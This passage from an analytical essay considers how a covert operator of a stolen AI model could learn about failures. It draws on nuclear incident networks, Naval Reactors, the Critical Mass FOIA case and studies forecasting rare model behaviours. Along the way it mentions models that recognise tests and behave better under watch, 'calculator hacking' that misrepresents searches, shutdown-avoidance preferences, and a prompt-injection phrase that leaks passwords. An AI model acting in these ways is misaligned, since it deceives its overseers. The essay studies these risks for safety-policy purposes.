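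They also describe "lockout", a trap in which a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may not recognise the signs that it should start again, and has more to catch up on the longer it waits. A thief that ignores research on training could likewise read about an odd result at another developer and not realise that it applied to its own copy.

Joining a network does not supply the knowledge needed to understand its reports. Three Mile Island received reports from other plants, but the people who screened them had no nuclear background. Some thieves, such as a rival developer or a government laboratory that trains its own models, would already have this knowledge. Running a system also teaches people about it, so even an inexperienced thief should get better at understanding the reports over time.

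Cohen and Levinthal studied innovation, not safety, and tested their theory on companies' research spending. Their theory also implies that a company's own research matters little when outside knowledge is easy to use. For example, "Test for flattery before you release a model" takes almost no expertise to follow. A thief would therefore miss more of the value of an explanation of causes than of a plain recommendation. This fits Dahlin and Baum's finding that railroads got more use out of agencies' recommendations than out of their analyses.

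### What the public could not read: the Critical Mass case

None of this helps if nobody publishes an account. In the nuclear industry, the public can read the event reports that plants file with the NRC, but not INPO's analyses of them.

The NRC also publishes warnings, though it has sometimes left the job to INPO. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the NRC issued about 90 information notices a year. Over two years, the NRC had dropped about 12 others because INPO had already alerted its members, so about 6% of the notices the NRC had thought worth sending never reached the public.

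One of these, in February 1990, concerned wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants. An outsider could probably have found the basic facts in the plants' own reports, but would have had to notice that the three cases were connected. Before Three Mile Island, utilities had failed to make a similar connection between nine stuck valves. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had covered the same problem.

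A consumer group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, had already tried to get INPO's reports through the courts. In January 1984 it asked the NRC for them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The reports contained much of what a one-way learner would want. According to the federal appeals court that heard the case (D.C. Circuit, 1991), they described significant events and their likely causes, recommended changes at other plants, and explained how particular plants had corrected smaller problems.

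INPO had been giving the NRC copies of its reports since 1982 on condition that the NRC did not pass them on. The NRC refused the request under Exemption 4 of the Act, which protects confidential commercial information, and the group sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (1986), the group argued that the NRC already received the underlying facts from the utilities and could analyse them itself. The group also argued that the NRC would not lose the information if the reports became public, because it could order the utilities to hand them over. It added that the reports went to nearly everyone who might be interested except the public.

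The NRC replied that it would probably stop receiving the reports if it broke its promise. The judge agreed, and thought voluntary reports would be more candid, accurate and timely than compulsory ones.

The appeals court was not satisfied with the evidence. INPO had said only that it would stop volunteering its reports to the NRC if the public could see them, not that it would stop writing them or sending them to its members. In 1991 a panel asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO. This was the most important factual question in the case, because disclosure would have done little to help outsiders if it made the reports less honest.

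All the D.C. Circuit's active judges reheard *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* and ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in August 1992, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) recounts. The majority held that commercial information given to the government voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so the NRC could withhold them without proving that disclosure would make them worse, and the courts never settled whether it would.

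The group warned that agencies and companies could now keep information secret by agreeing to call a submission voluntary. It alleged that the NRC had planned much broader compulsory reporting until INPO took over the job. The majority answered that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, not yet on the Supreme Court, objected in dissent that companies could make information confidential merely by withholding it for long enough.

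The 1992 ruling kept an older test for information that companies had to submit, under which a court asked whether disclosure would reduce the government's access to good information or cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019 in a case about food stamps. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, information is now confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy, whether or not the owner had to submit it.

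But a 2016 law lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled in a 2022 case about a drug company's records that these interests are the submitter's commercial or financial ones. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that information does not become commercial just because publishing it could bring bad publicity. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) argues that courts could use these two decisions to narrow the exemption again.

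A new request for INPO's reports might therefore have a better chance than the group had in 1992, though details of how a power plant runs may well still count as commercial. If the request succeeded, a covert operator could read the reports like anyone else. The NRC withheld the reports so that INPO would keep supplying them, but this also kept them from anyone who could not openly join.

### Software flaws and public post-mortems

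One-way learning works far better for ordinary software. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a free component used in many programs, disclosed a flaw that let attackers make it run their own code. The public entry listed the affected versions, and anyone could download a corrected version without giving a name. The first correction was incomplete, and the maintainers published another within days. A user in hiding could have completed nearly all six steps.

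A developer that corrects a flaw in its model normally keeps the corrected weights to itself, so the thief can read about the flaw but cannot download the fix. Attackers can read about the flaw too. Suppose a developer reveals that a certain phrase on a web page makes its model hand over passwords, and that it has retrained the model to ignore the phrase. The thief's copy still has the weakness, and if that copy reads web pages, an attacker could exploit it without knowing who was running it. Publication could then leave the thief worse off, unless the thief acted quickly.

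AI developers' post-mortems are also less predictable than software advisories. Advisories normally list the affected versions, but the developers in these two cases decided for themselves what to explain and when. OpenAI published its fuller account of GPT-4o a week after the update. An executive quoted by LeadDev pointed out that Anthropic's account of Claude Code appeared about seven weeks after the first faulty change.

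### Is reading enough?

A covert operator may lose very little by only reading. The main lesson of a serious failure is usually short and often public within days. A public announcement was enough to prompt Anthropic to search its test records in July 2026, and few of the details in a longer report would have made that search more worthwhile.

An operator that only reads reports also pays no membership fee, lends no engineers and creates no record of its own failures that a court could later demand. In the economic model by Gordon and colleagues, a firm that reads everything and contributes nothing does better than a full participant.

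Network members often neglect the warnings they receive, as Davis-Besse's owner did with the one about cracked nozzles. An outsider that acts on every public warning could easily be safer than a member that neglects its warnings.

This argument is right about diligence, but it depends on how much the public can read. Suppose a careless member acts on half the warnings it receives, and a careful outsider acts on 90% of those it can find. The outsider comes out ahead only if more than 56% of the warnings are public, since 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5. The public share may be that high for serious, visible failures, but this is very unlikely for near misses.

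The speed of publication varies in the same way. GPT-4o's flattery became public quickly because so many people saw it. The intrusions by Google's model in May 2026 became public only in September. A covert operator has a fair chance of finding a fault on its own if ordinary users would notice it at once, so the failures it most needs help with tend to be the slowest to become public.

### The gap in everyone else's data

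A covert operator that only reads reports also leaves its own failures out of the record. Suppose lawful operators run a model 90 million times in a year and covert operators run copies of it 10 million times. Suppose also that the covert operators have ten times as many serious failures per run because they lack the developer's safeguards.

| | Runs | Serious failures | Failures per million runs |
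|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful operators | 90 million | 90 | 1.0 |
| Covert operators | 10 million | 100 | 10.0 |
| Everyone | 100 million | 190 | 1.9 |

If only lawful operators report, the recorded rate is 1.0 per million, but the true rate across all use of the model is 1.9. The error equals the covert operators' share of runs multiplied by the difference between their failure rate and the lawful operators' rate, or 0.1 × (10 − 1) = 0.9. If both groups failed at the same rate, the recorded rate would be accurate, though based on fewer reports.

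The record can also overstate the failure rate. People harmed by a covert operator may report the failure without knowing who caused it. If they reported all 100 cases, the record would contain 190 failures but only 90 million runs, and the rate would appear to be 2.1 per million runs.

The first error would not mislead a lawful operator estimating its own risk, because 1.0 is the correct rate for operators like it. But a government estimating the total harm from the model would miss more than half of that harm. The developer would also lose useful evidence about its safeguards, since the covert operators are the ones running the model without them.

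Everyone would probably also learn of new faults later. Suppose a new kind of failure makes up 1% of failures among both lawful and covert operators. If both groups reported, the first case would appear in the record after about six months on average. If only lawful operators reported, it would take about 13 months. A covert operator would see the failure first 53% of the time, and if the fault lay in the weights, a report could have let the developer correct it for all its customers.

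These figures assume a lot of covert use. If covert operators accounted for only one in 1,000 runs, the same tenfold difference would change the overall rate by less than 1%. Nobody can correct the record for the missing cases, because nobody knows how many covert runs there are or how often they fail. But there is no publicly documented case of anyone secretly running a stolen frontier model, so lawful companies that keep their failures private almost certainly leave a much larger gap in the record today.

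## What a covert operator can put in the network's place

A covert operator can't learn about most near misses by reading, so it would need another way to learn about them. It could record its own small failures much more carefully, test the model for failures that haven't happened yet, or steal the developer's incident reports. The US Navy's reactor programme is the best evidence for the first approach. It has combined secrecy with close study of its own mistakes for more than 75 years.

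### A secret fleet that learns

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, often called Naval Reactors, is responsible for the reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. At the end of 2025 the Navy had 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear carriers and three training ships, according to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026). The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) reports that these vessels and their predecessors have travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power.

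NASA (2003) studied the naval reactor programme for practices it could use in human spaceflight, and reported that the programme had had no reactor accidents in 5,400 reactor-years. The Poisson calculation puts the accident rate below one per 1,800 reactor-years on that record. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counts more than 7,600 reactor-years, which would lower the bound to about one per 2,500 if there has still been no accident.

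The Navy's fleet amounts to a pool of its own, with many crews running different equipment, and a lone operator could not match it in a lifetime. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, counts 562 reactor cores of 33 designs.

Naval Reactors requires ships to report any deviation from the expected performance of equipment or people, even a mistake in training. The ship proposes a way to prevent a repeat, and engineers at headquarters review the proposal. Other parts of the programme receive the report so they can take the same precaution, and the programme's director gets a copy.

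Most of these reports are dull. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined more than 1,700 of the 12,000 reports that had come from the programme's land-based prototype reactors by 1991. It found blown fuses, loose wires and procedural errors by trainees.

The programme sorts problems into incidents, near misses and deficiencies. After an incident, the ship's captain writes directly to the director. After a near miss, management typically holds a formal review. Even an event too minor to report gets a critique, a prompt meeting where the people involved establish the facts without assigning blame. In the invented hospital case, the careless password would have counted as a deficiency, and someone would have asked about it eight months before the patient died.

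Naval Reactors also trains its staff on accidents elsewhere, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its contractors read the NRC's bulletins about faulty components in commercial plants, check whether any naval plant has the same part, and repair or replace it. A covert operator could do the same with public accounts. A small operator can hardly do without outside experience if the Navy still needs it after thousands of reactor-years.

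### Who checks the crews

An examining board of four to seven people tests each ship's reactor crew every year. It watches the crew handle simulated emergencies and reports to both the ship's command and Naval Reactors. At shipyards and training reactors, headquarters representatives inspect without notice at any hour and can stop unsafe work.

Some checks come from outside the Navy. The NRC reviews the safety analyses for new reactor designs. In the early 1990s GAO spent 14 months examining the programme's laboratories and sites, with unrestricted access to staff and records, and found no significant deficiencies. That finding deserves more weight than NASA's praise, because NASA was looking for practices to copy and a Naval Reactors official helped verify its account.

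SUBSAFE is a certification system that protects submarines from flooding. The Navy created it within 54 days of the loss of the *Thresher*, which killed all 129 people on board. Investigators had concluded that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, and they also found poor specifications, shipbuilding and record-keeping.

The Navy has since lost one submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which NAVSEA says was not SUBSAFE-certified. If the earlier rate of one loss every three years had continued, the chance of no further loss between 1968 and 2025 would have been less than one in 100 million. Luck cannot explain the improvement, although changes in submarine design and training may account for some of it.

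*Changing Business as Usual* reports that under SUBSAFE, the managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A third office enforces the rules. Certification can also be revoked. *Lessons from the Loss of the USS Thresher (SSN 593)* (2020) recounts that the *Vermont* lost its certification this way in January 2020, before it entered service.

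SpaceRef describes a period of lapses in the programme, when audits found discrepancies and several SUBSAFE components failed. In response, the Navy's chief engineer had a group of senior submarine specialists review the whole programme.

### What a small group could copy

The Navy keeps most of the technical requirements for its reactors secret, but not the reactors' existence. It publishes the size of the fleet and an annual report on radioactivity in the harbours its ships use, and the Environmental Protection Agency has carried out its own surveys there. The Navy can let GAO's auditors in because they already know the ships exist, whereas a covert operator has to hide its existence from such auditors.

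| Navy practice | Could a covert group of 20 people copy it? |
|---|---|
| Report every small deviation | Yes, and software can record everything an AI agent does |
| Establish the facts without blame | Yes, if the group's leaders want to |
| Study accidents elsewhere | Yes, where someone has published an account |
| Have a second team review changes | Partly, but both teams would probably answer to the same person |
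| Give outside inspectors the power to stop work | Hardly, because each inspector would have to know the secret |
| Learn from many crews and designs | No, because extra copies of a model in one setting add little variety |

A covert AI operator can have AI models read its logs, as Anthropic did when it searched its test records. Naval Reactors had no such option for most of its history. With this help, 20 people could review far more events than they could read themselves. But another copy of the stolen model may overlook the kinds of mistakes that it tends to make. The operator would do better to use a different model with publicly available weights, which it could run without telling anyone.

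The group would also lack the history of what it was running. According to NAVSEA, the Navy keeps a submarine's certification records for the submarine's entire life, and Naval Reactors encourages its engineers to write "Why?" documents that explain their technical decisions. Someone who steals only a model's weights gets none of the developer's reasons. Chernobyl's crews had a similar problem, because nobody had told them the main reason for the limit on withdrawn control rods.

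A government could copy much more. An intelligence agency could run a stolen model in several departments and appoint inspectors who were allowed to know about it but did not work for the managers using it. The agency would still need years to build a useful record, and its inspectors would be less free than GAO to publish their findings.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

An operator can also test its model instead of waiting for failures, but a test of 1,000 requests will usually miss a failure that happens once in 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a way to estimate the risk of such failures from tests in which none occurred.

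A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that got a safe answer in the test might get a harmful one on another try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a particular request produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 can pass the same test as a request with a probability of one in a billion.

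The method concentrates on the riskiest requests. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample behave. The theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the extremes of very different distributions come to resemble one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. For the riskiest requests, the following relationship should then hold approximately:

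log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the fraction of requests that score at least ψ, and a and b are constants. A graph of the score against log n is therefore a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger number of requests.

Suppose a covert operator tests 1,000 requests to a file-tidying agent. The riskiest has a one in 1,000 chance of making the agent delete live records, and the tenth riskiest has a one in 10,000 chance. Ten requests in 1,000 is one in 100, so the tenth riskiest gives a rough estimate of the risk from the worst of 100 requests. If p is the chance of deletion, −log p (in base 10) is about 4 for the worst of 100 requests and 3 for the worst of 1,000. If −log p plotted against the number of requests is a straight line on log-log axes, each further tenfold increase in requests will again reduce it to three quarters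 of its previous value.

| Number of requests | −log p | Chance that the riskiest request causes a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |

If the operator had tried each of the 1,000 requests once, it would probably have seen no deletions. But according to the forecast, among 100,000 requests, at least one is likely to be quite dangerous.

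In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether requests would get Claude models to explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ones.

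They also gave a model instructions for various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by about five percentage points on average, but their forecasts of how many sets of instructions would make the model prefer the bad answer were typically off by a factor of about 11.

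That error is large, but the lone operator in the earlier example learned much less from five accident-free years, which could not rule out a rate 120 times the true one. The method also takes less computation for a thief than for most of the developer's customers, because anyone who has the weights can calculate the probability of a particular answer directly instead of requesting thousands of answers and counting.

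The largest forecasts covered only about 1,000 times as many requests as the test, and the test requests always came from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when people start using a model differently. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may use it in new settings.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to make tests more like ordinary use. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user and had a new model write the next reply. Automatic graders checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then did the same for the model's real conversations after its release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

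When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where a comparison was possible, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts. But the researchers' forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

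Williams and colleagues' worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what users asked. Forecasts made with the developer's software may therefore be unreliable for a thief who runs a stolen model on unfamiliar software.

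Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests. It labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests, and a similar share of replayed ones. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so a covert operator that writes its own tests could get falsely reassuring results.

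The operator has no access to ChatGPT's private conversations, but it could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations per model. Their estimates of how often a model would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. With WildChat, they were right about 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more often, and guessing would get 50%.

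That is a surprisingly good result for old public data. However, WildChat contains conversations with a model, and a covert operator may want an agent that changes files and runs programs. The operator's own logs would be more useful for that. Before changing the model or its instructions, the operator could replay old tasks and look for new failures.

The operator would need to simulate the agent's tools, because an agent that replayed a deletion on live records could cause the accident the test was meant to prevent. OpenAI did this with a second model that generated the tools' responses. When the second model had access to the original task, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, another model could not reliably distinguish the simulated work from real work. A small group could build something similar, though it would have far fewer past tasks to draw on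 than the 120,000 OpenAI used.

### The setting nobody tested

Both methods start with a set of requests, so they can miss a failure that none of those requests could cause. In the earlier example, a fault appears in one of every 50 hospital records systems, so an operator with four systems would probably have none with the fault. Every request it tested would then have an elicitation probability of zero for that failure.

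The operator also has to know what kind of failure to measure. Williams and colleagues partly avoid this requirement by having an automatic audit search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective trial, the audit found calculator hacking, which would have been new at the time. That is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the fault was fairly common. A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million.

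March, Sproull and Tamuz's strategy of simulating events that did not happen has the same weakness, because somebody has to imagine the event first. Anthropic, for example, added its most revealing cybersecurity tests only after the real intrusions of 2026.

Testing therefore works best when combined with other operators' experience. An operator can learn from an incident elsewhere what to test for, and can then measure, without harming anyone, how often its own system fails in that way. A covert operator can learn what to test for from others' incidents only if they are published.

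### Stealing the developer's reports

A thief who got into the developer's systems once could, in principle, return for its private incident reports. These could supply much of what the public record lacks, including near misses, the requests that caused them, and counts of the harmful commands the developer's filters had blocked. But the reports would soon become less useful. The OpenAI study covers four successive models between August 2025 and March 2026, so within months most new reports would probably concern models the thief did not have. The thief could steal each new model as well, but each intrusion would give the developer another chance to notice, and it could then plant false reports. The thief also could not ask the engineers who wrote the reports what they had left out. And if the thief had retrained its copy, removed a safeguard or connected the model to new tools, the reports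 could not cover the effects, because the developer had never run that version.
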